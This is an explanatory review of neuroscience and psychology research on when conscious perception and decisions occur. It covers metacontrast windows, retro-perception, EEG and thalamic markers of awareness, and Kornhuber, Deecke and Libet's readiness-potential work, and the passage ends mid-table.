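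The gap between the offsets did not determine whether they fused. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues presented offsets at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two fused despite being 330 milliseconds apart, but people could report the last one separately, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. The offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds also stayed separate when the central line was straight. Offsets seem to fuse within a window that opens when the stream starts and closes up to 450 milliseconds later, when another window follows.

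The window depends on elapsed time. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* (2023) reports that offsets fused over roughly the same time when shorter gaps between lines fitted about 16 lines instead of 10 into 425 milliseconds. The window is also hard to interrupt. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) flashed a large ring during the stream, and the offsets fused as usual. Leaving out three lines from the middle stopped offsets on either side from fusing, but it did not start a new window. Two offsets therefore combine only if they fall in the same window and seem to belong to one continuous moving object.

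These experiments show that the perceived offset of a line can depend on another line shown up to 450 milliseconds later. Participants reported only the offset, so the results don't show that people see nothing until the window closes. They might see a stream of lines within 100 or 200 milliseconds and get a settled impression of its offset later. The delay would also differ from line to line. The perception of an offset at the start of a 450-millisecond window would be delayed by the full 450 milliseconds, whereas that of one at 400 milliseconds would be delayed by only 50, plus processing time.

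### Changing a stimulus after it has gone

In sequential metacontrast, the lines are still appearing while their offsets combine. Another experiment avoided this complication by showing two lines with opposite offsets in the same place, one immediately after the other, for 30 milliseconds each. People saw a single line. The experimenters adjusted the offsets so that people reported the direction of each equally often, then applied a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex at the back of the head. The pulse shifted people's reports towards the first offset or the second, depending on when it came.

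The pulse could still change what people perceived hundreds of milliseconds after the lines had gone. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) gives the limit as 400 milliseconds, and a later paper from the same laboratory gives 360. On either figure, the brain was still combining the offsets long after the 60-millisecond display had ended. Herzog and colleagues infer that, in these conditions, people could not have become conscious of the line before 400 milliseconds.

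Like Libet's masking experiments, this one is open to the objection that the person had already seen the line and the pulse changed only their memory of it. Because the pulse was over visual cortex, it is less likely to have changed how they chose or carried out the response. But the visual cortex could also hold a short-lived memory of what someone has already seen.

Drawing people's attention to a stimulus after it has disappeared can help them perceive it. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues briefly showed a faint patch of stripes inside one of two rings. Between 100 and 400 milliseconds later, one of the rings dimmed for a moment. It was as likely to be the empty ring as the one that had held the patch, so the cue gave no information about where the patch had been. Yet when the ring that had held the patch dimmed, people judged the tilt of the stripes more accurately and said they had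 seen the patch more clearly. Sergent's group calls this effect "retro-perception". Later work suggests that the cue makes people more likely to see the patch at all, without sharpening their impression of a patch they would have seen anyway.

Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, raise three doubts about that experiment. People can take over 100 milliseconds longer to perceive a faint stimulus than a bright one, so the earliest cues might have arrived before people perceived the patch. A bright ring around the patch might also interfere with its stripes, in which case dimming the ring would help even if it had no effect on attention. And people had to wait for a prompt before answering, so the experiment could have tested memory rather than perception.

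Szaszkó and colleagues removed the prompt and used easily visible, high-contrast patches. The cue then made no difference to accuracy, though a cue in the wrong place did affect how quickly people responded. In a second experiment, people relied more on the cue as the target became harder to see. The lack of an effect on accuracy isn't conclusive, because people answered after about half a second on average, so a cue at 400 milliseconds had little time to influence them. Still, the evidence that a late cue can decide whether someone sees a stimulus comes mainly from stimuli that are hard to see.

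A cue beside the target both alerts people and directs their attention to a place. Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, tested whether alerting alone would help people see a target. They showed a faint striped patch at the centre of the screen and played a tone through headphones up to 400 milliseconds before or after it. Each of the four experiments had 35 participants. Tones before the patch reliably helped people to see it. In the three experiments where the patch was set to be visible about half the time, tones after it had no effect.

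In their fourth experiment, Rodríguez-San Esteban and colleagues made the patch easier to see, aiming for 75 per cent. People now said "seen" more often when a tone came 200 milliseconds after the patch than when there was no tone, but not when the tone came 400 milliseconds after it. Tones after the patch did not clearly improve people's ability to distinguish trials with a patch from trials without one, and in a direct comparison the benefit did not differ reliably from that in the previous experiment. The researchers say that the tone may only have made people more confident about a patch they had already seen. The result is weak evidence about when experience occurs.

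Sergent's result is stronger, but it can also be explained without late consciousness. Block thinks people can experience more than they can report. On his view, the person could have experienced the faint patch at once, and the cue could have helped them hold on to it long enough to report it.

### The 2026 brain recordings

If offsets combine unconsciously before people perceive the result, researchers should be able to record brain activity from both stages. In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) tried to do this with sequential metacontrast and EEG. Eighteen people attended to the right-hand stream, which lasted 271 milliseconds, and pressed a button after each trial to report a left or right offset. The experimenters had adjusted the size of the offset beforehand so that each person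 would answer correctly 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Some streams contained one offset, at 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds. People reported its direction correctly on 70 per cent of trials on average, wherever it was in the stream. Other streams had an offset at 0 and an opposite one at 100 or 200 milliseconds. The experimenters had asked people to report the first offset if they saw two, but people's answers matched its direction only 47 per cent of the time. When a stream had no offset, answers matched a randomly chosen direction 49 per cent of the time.

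Menétrey and colleagues then trained a computer program to tell the kinds of trial apart from the pattern of voltages across 128 electrodes. They reasoned that if people cannot tell how many offsets there were or where they appeared, brain activity that carries this information must be unconscious. They expected activity that corresponds to what people report to be closer to the conscious percept.

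The program could tell a stream with one offset from a stream with none about 200 milliseconds after the offset appeared. The pattern it used was at first strongest at the back of the head, over the visual areas. At about 400 to 600 milliseconds, this gave way to a different pattern, strongest further up, over the centre and the parietal lobes. These times are for streams with a single offset and are measured from the start of the stream.

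| Offset shown at | Program detects the offset from | One pattern gives way to the other at about | Program separates right from wrong answers from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 360 | 480 |
| 100 | 330 | 460 | 460 |
| 200 | 370 | 570 | 570 |

The second column shows that the brain kept track of when the offset occurred, although people saw it along the whole stream. The program could also distinguish one offset from two, and an opposite offset at 100 milliseconds from one at 200. It relied on the occipital pattern, at the back of the head, for those comparisons, and on the later, centro-parietal pattern to separate right answers from wrong ones.

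Menétrey and colleagues therefore interpret the occipital pattern as unconscious processing of the individual offsets. They think the important event is the change from one pattern to the other, which marks a shift to a single combined version of the stream. They don't claim to have timed consciousness. They write that the later pattern might come before the experience or reflect what the brain does with the percept afterwards.

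### Does the later pattern reflect the percept or the judgement?

The centro-parietal pattern resembles a large EEG wave called the P300. This wave often disappears when people clearly see a stimulus but don't have to report it, which suggests that it has more to do with using a percept than having one. In this experiment people had to judge left or right on every trial. They pressed the button at around 900 milliseconds, so the movement can't explain a pattern that begins before 500. But they could easily have been deciding by then.

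Comparing right and wrong answers doesn't settle the matter. The offset was small enough that people got it wrong on 30 per cent of trials. When they were right, they probably saw the offset more clearly, but they were probably also more confident and decided more easily. A pattern that reflects any of these differences would distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The streams with two opposite offsets offer a better test. If the offsets cancel, people see a straight stream, so a pattern that follows the percept should look the same as it does with no offset and different from how it looks with one. Instead, the later pattern helped the program tell two opposite offsets from none, and did not emerge when the program had to tell two offsets from one.

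Menétrey and colleagues suggest that the offsets usually combine unevenly, so that people see a small offset to the left on some trials and to the right on others. People's answers would then match the first offset about half the time, even though they never saw a straight line. This is plausible, and there is separate evidence that brain activity just before a trial predicts which offset will dominate. But the pattern supports the researchers' interpretation only if people saw these small offsets, and nobody asked them whether they did. A choice between left and right cannot distinguish a person who saw a straight line and guessed from one who saw a small offset.

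A version in which people only watch the streams would help, as Menétrey and colleagues say. If the later pattern vanished while people still saw the offsets normally, it would reflect the judgement they had been asked to make. For now, the experiment is good evidence that information about the separate offsets remains in the brain after they have begun to combine, but much weaker evidence that the percept becomes conscious at 400 milliseconds or later.

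The evidence also doesn't settle whether the earlier pattern is unconscious. People can't report the offsets separately at the end of a trial, but they might have been briefly aware of the first one and then lost that awareness. The occipital pattern resembles an EEG response that some researchers regard as the earliest sign of awareness, so they would place the start of conscious activity about 200 milliseconds earlier.

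### Perception in separate moments

Herzog and colleagues explain all these results with a two-stage model. The brain first analyses a scene unconsciously and in fine temporal detail, for up to about 400 milliseconds. When it settles on a stable interpretation, everything in that interpretation becomes conscious at once. Nothing further becomes conscious until the next interpretation is ready.

They compare this to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute. Unlike the watch, the brain would not update at regular intervals. A simple scene might take little time and a crowded football pitch much more, so the model has no fixed delay.

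Herzog and colleagues argue that people can perceive motion and duration even if experience comes in separate moments, because the brain represents time in the same way as colour. On their account, when a green line appears for 50 milliseconds, the brain labels it "green" and "50 milliseconds", and the person becomes conscious of both labels together, some time later. This account distinguishes the time of an experience from experienced time, without Libet's assumption that the brain dates everything back to the primary evoked potential.

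The model explains why people can detect timing differences of only 3 milliseconds in some motion displays, yet see two discs as simultaneous when about 40 milliseconds separate them. The two findings are compatible if the fine timing is available only to unconscious processing. But Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot show what people experience, if anything, while the brain is still combining features. So the model proposes that people are not yet conscious of the stimulus during those 400 milliseconds, but no one has observed this.

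### Objections from continuous perception

Postdiction is compatible with continuous experience. In Eagleman's comparison with a television show, the broadcast is edited and delayed, but viewers still see a continuous picture. The psychologist Peter White has proposed that the brain combines information over a continuously sliding window rather than in separate moments. Wiest and Puniani (2025) reply in *Conscious active inference II* that White's view implies people perceive each stimulus as soon as its signal arrives, regardless of what follows, but that a later stimulus can stop them from perceiving an earlier one.

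This reply works only against a sliding window with no delay. If conscious perception ran continuously but 200 milliseconds behind, a later stimulus could still change an earlier one before it became conscious. Masking is evidence for either a delay or a revised memory, but it does not show whether perception is continuous.

Herzog and colleagues have a better argument. If the brain simply averaged over a sliding window, people shown two brief lines with opposite offsets, one after the other, should see the first offset, then a mixture, then the second. Instead, they see a single, unchanging line. A defender of the continuous view could reply that the first and last phases are too short to notice. If the window were 400 milliseconds long and each line lasted 30, both lines would be fully inside the window for 340 milliseconds, while the first and last phases would last only 60 milliseconds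 each.

The results with offsets at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds are harder to explain with a sliding window. Such a window should combine the last two offsets, which are 160 milliseconds apart, at least as readily as the first two, which are 330 apart, but people combined only the first two. This is the best evidence for separate windows, but it applies to one kind of display with an abrupt start. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues say nobody yet knows when such windows begin in ordinary vision, where there is always something to see.

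The timings in the 2026 experiment also don't fit easily with separate windows. If a window opens at the start of the stream and everything in it becomes conscious when it closes, the change between the two patterns should come at about the same time after the start, wherever the offset is. Instead it came 360 to 370 milliseconds after the offset in all three cases. Menétrey and colleagues suggest that an offset might open its own window, but the 2019 experiments had indicated that the window opens at the start of the stream. Perhaps neither pattern marks the end of a window.

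Tomer Fekete and colleagues object to separate moments because large groups of neurons change their activity gradually. For perception to jump from one state to the next, they argue, at least some neurons would have to switch almost instantaneously, far faster than they normally do. Wiest and Puniani answer that recordings do show sudden switches between patterns across the whole brain. But they don't think ordinary neural mechanisms can explain those switches, so they turn to a theory few neuroscientists accept, which links consciousness to quantum effects inside neurons.

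A less drastic answer is that a gradual process can still have a fairly sharp result, as when water slowly fills a bucket until it tips. But if the change takes, say, 50 milliseconds, the percept does not become conscious at an exact instant, and Dennett and Kinsbourne's doubts about such instants also apply to Herzog's moments.

### Consciousness as a form of memory

In 2022 the neurologist Andrew Budson and two colleagues, Kenneth Richman and Elizabeth Kensinger, proposed that consciousness originally developed as part of episodic memory, which lets people recall particular events and recombine them to imagine new ones. On their theory, people perceive, decide and act unconsciously, and a moment later consciously remember having done so. They argued that consciousness was only later used for other things, such as language and solving problems.

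If this is right, postdiction is to be expected, because memories can be revised and a memory of the last half-second can include whatever happened by the end of it. The theory would also explain why consciousness seems too slow to control a fast return in tennis, since on this view that is not its function.

People with severe amnesia are an obvious difficulty for the theory, because they can't form lasting memories of events but are plainly conscious. Budson and colleagues count sensory memory, which lasts a fraction of a second, and working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, as parts of the same conscious system. This deals with amnesia but makes the theory less distinctive, since almost everyone agrees that the brain must briefly hold a stimulus to perceive it. The review *Information Integration and Information Storage in Retinotopic and Non-Retinotopic Sensory Memory*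 (2021), for instance, discusses sequential metacontrast as a case of sensory memory, while Herzog's group uses the same display to study unconscious perception.

Postdiction doesn't favour the memory theory over its rivals, because people would give the same reports if they had an early experience and their memory of it was then revised (an Orwellian revision). Budson and colleagues need separate evidence that there was no experience before the memory.

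## When brain activity separates seen from unseen, since 2005

The two EEG patterns in the 2026 recordings from Herzog's laboratory resemble two signals that researchers had debated for twenty years. One appears about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus and the other starts at about 300, and each has supporters who think it marks the start of conscious perception. If either side is right, researchers could use that signal to time an experience without a clock, an order judgement or an electrode that produces the sensation.

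Researchers present the same stimulus many times in conditions where people notice it only some of the time. The stimulus may be very faint, or followed by a mask, or shown in a rapid stream soon after another target, when people often miss it (the attentional blink). After each trial people say whether they saw the stimulus, and the researchers compare brain activity in the seen and unseen trials. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* that what appears on the screen should be the same in both, so that it cannot account for the difference. Many masking experiments do not meet this standard because they change the timing of the mask to make the stimulus visible.

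### An early signal and a late one

The Finnish psychologists Mika Koivisto and Antti Revonsuo drew attention to the early signal, which they named the *visual awareness negativity*. At about 200 milliseconds, the voltage over the back of the head is more negative when people see a stimulus than when they miss it. Not every laboratory had found this difference, so Eklund and Wiens ran a new test with faint striped patches, publishing their plan beforehand (*Visual awareness negativity is an early neural correlate of awareness*, 2018). They analysed only trials on which people correctly said where the patch was, whether or not they reported being aware of it. They found very strong evidence for the early negativity with both large and small patches.

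An early signal fits the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's *recurrent processing theory*. On this theory, a first sweep of activity through the visual areas is unconscious, and people become conscious of a stimulus when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, which can happen within about 200 milliseconds.

The late signal is the P3b, a form of the P300 wave. It is a large positive voltage towards the top and back of the head that typically begins around 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. In 2005 Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene recorded EEG while people watched for a word that the attentional blink sometimes made them miss. Much of the brain's early response was the same whether or not they saw the word. The later response, after about 250 milliseconds, appeared when people reported seeing the word and was absent when they did not.

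Dehaene and his colleagues explain this with *global neuronal workspace theory*. Many parts of the brain can process a word without the person being conscious of it. The word becomes conscious when activity suddenly spreads through a network that includes the prefrontal and parietal cortex, which makes the word available for speech, memory and deliberate action. They call this spread "ignition". Supporters of the theory can treat the early negativity as preparation for an experience, perhaps a sign of attention. If the early view is right, the P3b can be something the brain does with an experience it already has. Salti, Harel and Marti (2018), in *Conscious Perception*, thought the dispute might have no solution in this form, since many experiments find both signals.

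### Seeing without having to say so

In the usual comparison, someone who sees a faint square must also remember it, decide what it was and choose an answer. Someone who misses it still answers, but has no square to remember or judge. The late wave could therefore reflect remembering and deciding rather than seeing. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, compare the problem to checking whether a refrigerator light stays on when the door is shut, since the light is always on when you open the door to look.

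In an earlier experiment, Pitts and other colleagues gave people a distracting task while a pattern of short lines in the centre of the screen sometimes formed a square. After about ten minutes and more than 200 squares, roughly half said, when asked, that they had noticed no shape. Being asked about shapes alerted them, so they saw the squares when they repeated the task. In a final phase, people had to attend to the shapes. The early negativity was missing in people who had not noticed the squares, and it appeared once they had, even though the squares were still irrelevant to the task. The P3b appeared only when the squares were relevant. Squares never required a button press, so the P3b could not reflect the movement.

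*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* makes the fair objection that some people may have seen a few squares and forgotten them. After a long block of trials, they answered a questionnaire about something that was irrelevant to them and had happened, on average, more than five minutes earlier.

Pitts and colleagues avoided most of this problem in 2014 by using masks. They showed 18 people squares or red lines for either 16 milliseconds, which was too short for most of them to see, or 300 milliseconds, which was long enough to see easily. Afterwards they tested whether anyone could detect the 16-millisecond displays, and excluded the five people who did so even once. People looked for shapes in some blocks and colours in others, so each stimulus was sometimes relevant to the task and sometimes not. To allow for the difference in duration, the researchers subtracted the brain response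 to random lines shown for the same time.

For the squares, the P3b reached nearly 8 microvolts when people could see them and had to attend to them, and it was absent otherwise. For the red lines, it was about 8 microvolts when they were visible and relevant, 1.7 when they were visible but irrelevant, and 1.3 when they were relevant but invisible. Most of the wave evidently depends on the task, and a small P3b can occur without any reported awareness.

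In 2020 Michael Cohen and colleagues did a similar experiment with masked pictures of animals and objects. They found a strong P3b when people reported what they saw and none when they did not have to. But people may pay less attention to pictures they don't have to report, and so see them less clearly. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, confirmed this but found that the loss of clarity did not change the size of the P3b, so it can't explain why the wave disappears. Mazzi, Mazzeo and Savazzi (2020), in *Late Positivity Does Not Meet the Criteria*, also rejected the late wave as a marker of awareness, after changing the standard people used for saying they had seen something.

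The case against the P3b is now strong. Bola and Doradzińska (2021), in *Perceptual Awareness Negativity*, point out that some clearly visible stimuli don't produce it and some invisible ones do. The case for the early negativity is weaker, because ruling out the P3b doesn't show that the negativity is the experience. In the 2014 experiment, the negativity was about twice as large for squares that were relevant to the task as for squares that weren't. People could see both, so at least part of the signal seems to reflect attention.

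### Sounds that nobody had to judge

Losing the P3b would not refute the late view if some other late activity remained. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues looked for such activity in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021). They played twenty people vowels in continuous noise, some too faint to hear and some fairly clear. In one session, participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In another, the same sounds played while they did unrelated things, such as mental arithmetic.

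The researchers wanted to know whether the brain's response grows smoothly as a sound gets louder or jumps between two states. The average response can't settle this, because the average of many jumps can also rise smoothly. Variation between trials is more informative. Suppose a sound pushes activity up by an amount *d* on a fraction *p* of trials and leaves it alone on the rest. This adds to the usual variance an amount equal to

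*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

which is zero if the jump never happens or always happens, and largest if it happens half the time. Variation should therefore peak for sounds that people hear about half the time. If the response simply grew with loudness, there would be no reason to expect a peak there.

Up to about 250 milliseconds, variation in brain activity stayed level or rose gently with loudness. After that, it was greatest for sounds near the threshold of hearing, as expected from a jump in activity. Activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds also predicted fairly well which sounds people would report hearing.

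When people had no task involving the sounds, the P3b-like wave vanished, but another pattern of late activity lasted until about 700 milliseconds and still showed the peak in variation. The same pattern seemed to be present during the listening task, underneath the activity involved in answering. The researchers sometimes interrupted people to ask what they were thinking about, and 19 per cent of the time people said it was the sound. Late activity predicted these answers better than chance.

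This is the late view's best evidence that doesn't rely on a report after every sound. However, people can hear a sound without having it on their mind. Someone could hear a vowel, go on with their arithmetic and truthfully answer that they were thinking about the arithmetic. The jump at 250 to 300 milliseconds might be when a sound already heard captures their attention.

It is also unclear which parts of the brain remain active when people don't report what they see. Sergent and colleagues estimated from scalp recordings that part of the prefrontal cortex remains active. Stockart and colleagues showed faint faces to 29 patients with electrodes inside their brains. They trained a program to distinguish seen faces from unseen ones using brain activity recorded while patients reported with a button press. When patients only watched, the program could still tell brighter faces from dimmer ones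 using activity in visual cortex, but not in frontal or parietal cortex. Stockart and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out the frontal cortex, since the electrodes could have missed activity in small groups of cells.

### A joint test of two theories

In the largest recent study, by the Cogitate Consortium, supporters of global workspace theory and of a rival, *integrated information theory*, together wrote down in advance what each theory predicted and what would count against it. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a network of neurons affects itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the cortex. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

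Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report results from 256 people. They measured blood flow in the brain in 120 people, magnetic fields outside the head in 102, and electrical activity inside the brain in 34 patients with epilepsy. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while looking out for a few targets. Most of the analysis concerned pictures that were not targets.

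The different durations made it possible to test what the brain does while an experience continues. If the global workspace theory is right, the prefrontal cortex should respond briefly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a picture appears, and again after it disappears, when the person becomes conscious of the blank screen. Integrated information theory implies that activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the experience.

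In the patients, a program could tell faces from objects using activity at the back of the brain for about as long as the picture was on the screen, with over 95 per cent accuracy. With prefrontal activity, accuracy was about 70 per cent, and the program could tell them apart only from about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared. So the prefrontal response to a new picture came at roughly the expected time. But in the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. A looser search found a single electrode that responded about 150 milliseconds after each change.

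This is a serious problem for the idea that people become conscious of any change through a late burst of prefrontal activity, because everyone could see the picture disappear and electrodes elsewhere picked up a response when it did. Integrated information theory did better on duration but also had failures. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, and the predicted long-lasting synchrony between visual areas was missing. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still visible.

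*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later commentary, argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the two theories. For the timing of experience, the main limitation is that people saw every picture. Without unseen trials, the results cannot separate the start of conscious activity from the unconscious activity before it. Activity that lasts as long as an experience could still begin before the experience does. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from many individual neurons.

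### Recordings from the thalamus

Most of this work is about the cortex, but Libet's patients also felt sensations when a current stimulated the thalamus. In 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues published recordings in *Science* from the thalamus of five men who had electrodes deep in the brain as part of treatment for severe headaches. According to Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*, the men looked at a central point while a patterned stimulus, often very faint, appeared to one side. They then moved their eyes to show whether they had seen it and where it had been.

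From about 200 milliseconds, activity in the participants' thalamus differed between patterns they saw and patterns they missed. The difference came earlier and was stronger in the inner parts of the thalamus than in its lower parts or in the prefrontal cortex. Preparing to move their eyes can't easily explain these results, because participants moved their eyes whether or not they had seen anything and could not plan the movement until after a delay. The abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* gives the inner parts a "gate role" because their slow rhythms seemed to drive activity in the prefrontal cortex.

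However, a gate might open before an experience begins. Dolan mentions that activity in the same regions was already more synchronised before a pattern appeared if the men went on to see it. The thalamus may partly determine how ready someone is to notice things. The men also had to decide on every trial whether they had seen a pattern, even if they could not yet plan the eye movement.

Other recordings make it less likely that the result is specific to five men. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* reports that in seven patients, a response in the thalamus accompanied conscious perception. It began at about 250 milliseconds, between the early negativity and the P3b. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* also implicates the thalamus in the perception of touch. Surgical patients received faint vibrations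 on the palm and said after a delay whether they had noticed them. Some neurons in the thalamus responded differently to vibrations the patients noticed than to those they missed.

### What the latencies measure

All the main differences begin before half a second.

| Signal | Time after stimulus | Share of half a second | When people need not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early negativity (Pitts and colleagues) | 200–240 ms | 40–48% | Remains |
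| Thalamus (Fang and colleagues) | From about 200 ms | 40% | Not tested |
| Jump in response to sounds (Sergent and colleagues) | From 250–300 ms | 50–60% | Remains |
| P3b (Pitts and colleagues) | 380–480 ms | 76–96% | Mostly disappears |

These are all times of measured brain activity, not of experience. The thalamic and sound figures are roughly when the researchers could first detect a difference, which depends on the strength of the signal and the number of trials. The figures for the early negativity and the P3b are the periods around the peak in which the researchers measured each wave, so the waves may have begun somewhat earlier.

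A difference can also come much too early or too late to be the start of an experience. Stockart and colleagues describe a study in which sounds that people heard produced a response in part of the frontal cortex after 25 milliseconds, while the response to missed sounds stayed mostly in the auditory cortex. In other experiments, each eye saw a different picture, and the one people were aware of changed every few seconds. Up to 1.5 seconds before they reported a change, activity in visual cortex could indicate which picture they would see next. Even within the prefrontal and parietal cortex, the latency of the difference ranges from about 200 to over 500 milliseconds, depending on the neurons, the task and the stimulus. Stockart and colleagues conclude that exact latencies are probably of little use for choosing between theories.

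Libet could also have accepted every number in the table. He thought that brain activity had to *last* for up to half a second to produce an experience, so a difference at 200 milliseconds could be the start of that activity. The jump in response to sounds did last from about 250 to 700 milliseconds. But this doesn't show that the experience comes at the end of the response, and none of these studies found a change at 500 milliseconds that would mark when the experience begins.

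Most of this evidence concerns vision, while Libet's half-second came from touch. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* puts the early negativity at about 200 to 250 milliseconds for sights, sounds and touches. That is close to the 230 milliseconds that Libet's lemniscus results suggest for a faint touch if there is no backdating, and well above Pockett's figure of 80 milliseconds. The agreement is encouraging but rough, since nobody knows whether the negativity comes before, during or after the experience. These experiments also use stimuli that are hard to notice, and a firm touch could become conscious sooner.

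Salti and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one decisive moment. In an earlier experiment, Salti and others tracked how the brain represented a stimulus over time. When people missed the stimulus, the representation stayed much the same and faded over about 350 milliseconds. When they saw it, the representation kept changing from about 160 milliseconds. Salti and colleagues propose that a stimulus is conscious for as long as the brain keeps updating its representation to fit with everything else the person perceives. On this view, the early and late signals are stages of one process, and different tasks make different stages stand out.

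This would explain why experiments disagree about the timing. The disagreement would also make sense if, as Dennett and Kinsbourne suspected, experience has no exact starting moment. Alternatively, experience could begin at an exact time that varies with the stimulus, or the experiments could be detecting different events before and after it begins.

### Hands that move before people report seeing

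If people become conscious of a stimulus after 200 milliseconds or more, some of their movements must begin before they are conscious of what prompted them. In the 1991 reaching experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, the hand began to change course about 100 milliseconds after the object changed position, but people did not call out that they had noticed until about 420 milliseconds after the change.

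The gap of about 320 milliseconds includes the time it takes to start speaking, whereas the hand was already moving and only had to change direction. Churchland's volunteers needed 358 milliseconds to say "go" after a touch, so 420 milliseconds to respond aloud to a visual change is not especially slow. People might have seen the object move at any time between 100 and 300 milliseconds.

Fast sport raises the same issue. Suppose a tennis player must begin a return 300 milliseconds after the ball leaves the opponent's racket. If it takes 500 milliseconds to become conscious of the ball's flight, that experience can't guide the start of the stroke. The player can still hit the ball, because years of practice have linked its flight to the arm's movements, and vision can guide the arm without awareness, as it seems to guide responses when people detect stimuli they say they did not see. The player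 may also have decided consciously, before the serve, where to stand and what kind of return to attempt.

Fast, skilled action is possible whether awareness is late or takes only 100 milliseconds, so the speed of such action doesn't show that awareness is late.

A 2026 EEG study, *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, examined deliberate movements that people could not report. Participants solved a sliding-block puzzle, and a question sometimes appeared after a move to test whether they had been aware of making it. They were less often aware of a move when the question came later, so some moves may have been conscious at the time and then forgotten. The researchers compared short and long delays to check that forgetting did not explain their results. Starting about 100 milliseconds before the movement, a positive voltage over the front of the head was larger for moves people were aware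 of than for the others.

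## Brain activity before the reported decision, 1965 to 1985

The dispute over decisions began with a search for signs of them in the brain. Researchers in Freiburg, Germany, found the first promising sign in 1964.

### Playing the tape backwards

The neurologist Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke were tired of research that treated the brain as only responding to stimuli. *Readiness for Movement* (Kornhuber and Deecke, 1989) describes how they decided, over lunch in an inn garden, to look for brain activity that comes before voluntary movements.

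They had an averaging computer, which the university had given the head of the hospital for turning down a job in Munich, according to World Neurology's *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*. The computer could average only the activity that followed a trigger, so if a movement triggered it, it missed the activity before the movement. They therefore recorded the EEG and the muscle activity on magnetic tape, turned the tape over and played it backwards. The movement now came first, and the computer could average the activity that had preceded it.

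*Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen* (Kornhuber and Deecke, 1965) gave the full results of 94 experiments with 12 students. In each experiment a student made 100 to 500 quick movements, such as pressing a key or squeezing a rubber ball, usually at irregular intervals. A slow negative drift in the EEG began on average 1 to 1.5 seconds before the muscle became active, though this varied from 0.4 to 4 seconds between experiments. The drift reached only 10 to 15 microvolts. The alpha rhythm, a regular EEG wave, is often five times as large and hides the drift in an ordinary recording. Kornhuber and Deecke often had to combine more than 100 recordings to make the drift visible. An earlier researcher, who superimposed 20 at a time, had found activity only after the movement.

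For comparison, they also moved the students' hands for them. Usually no drift came before these passive movements, but a similar one could develop if the movements came in a steady rhythm and the student was engaged in the task. The drift before voluntary movements grew when students concentrated and shrank when they stopped caring, so it seems to depend on the person's state of mind as well as on the coming movement.

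They called it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential. They thought it was part of the brain processes that people consciously experience as a readiness to act, which is nearly the opposite of an unconscious decision. By 1989 they described it as the sign of "planning, preparation, and initiation of volitional acts". Much of the later dispute is about which of these the drift reflects.

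### The 1983 experiment

Libet wondered whether people are already aware of wanting to move when the readiness potential begins. Few people would say they decide to lift a finger a second before they lift it. Libet and colleagues studied six right-handed students, but most of one woman's recordings were unusable, so the results come from five. After one or two training sessions, each student attended six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart.

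The student lay back in a chair about two metres from the round screen and began each trial when they felt ready. After a tone, they had one to three seconds to relax before the spot of light started moving from twelve o'clock. The student let it go round once and could then quickly flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand at any time. If they blinked, they had to let the spot go round again before moving, so that the need to blink would not prompt the movement.

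To discourage planning, the experimenters asked students to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time". The spot kept going for 500 to 800 milliseconds after the movement. In some sessions students then recalled its earlier position on the dial. In others they said whether its final position was earlier or later than the one they remembered. The two methods gave similar results.

Each series consisted of 40 trials, with one kind of report throughout:

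- In W series, students timed the urge to move, which the experimenters also called an intention or decision. Most students settled on "wanting" or "urge".
- In M series, they reported when they became aware that they had actually moved.
- In S series, they did not move. They felt a weak electrical pulse on the back of the hand at an unpredictable time and reported when they had felt it.

After each W series, the experimenters also asked whether any movement had come as a surprise, with no urge before it. Three of the five students reported such movements, usually only a few of the 40.

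### What the numbers were

Libet's group sorted the readiness potentials by shape and by when the main drift began. The drift began earliest in series where students had planned at least some of the movements. The times below are averages in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

| Students' description | Number of series | Start of main drift | W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | About 800 |
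| None planned | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
| None planned, later drift | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

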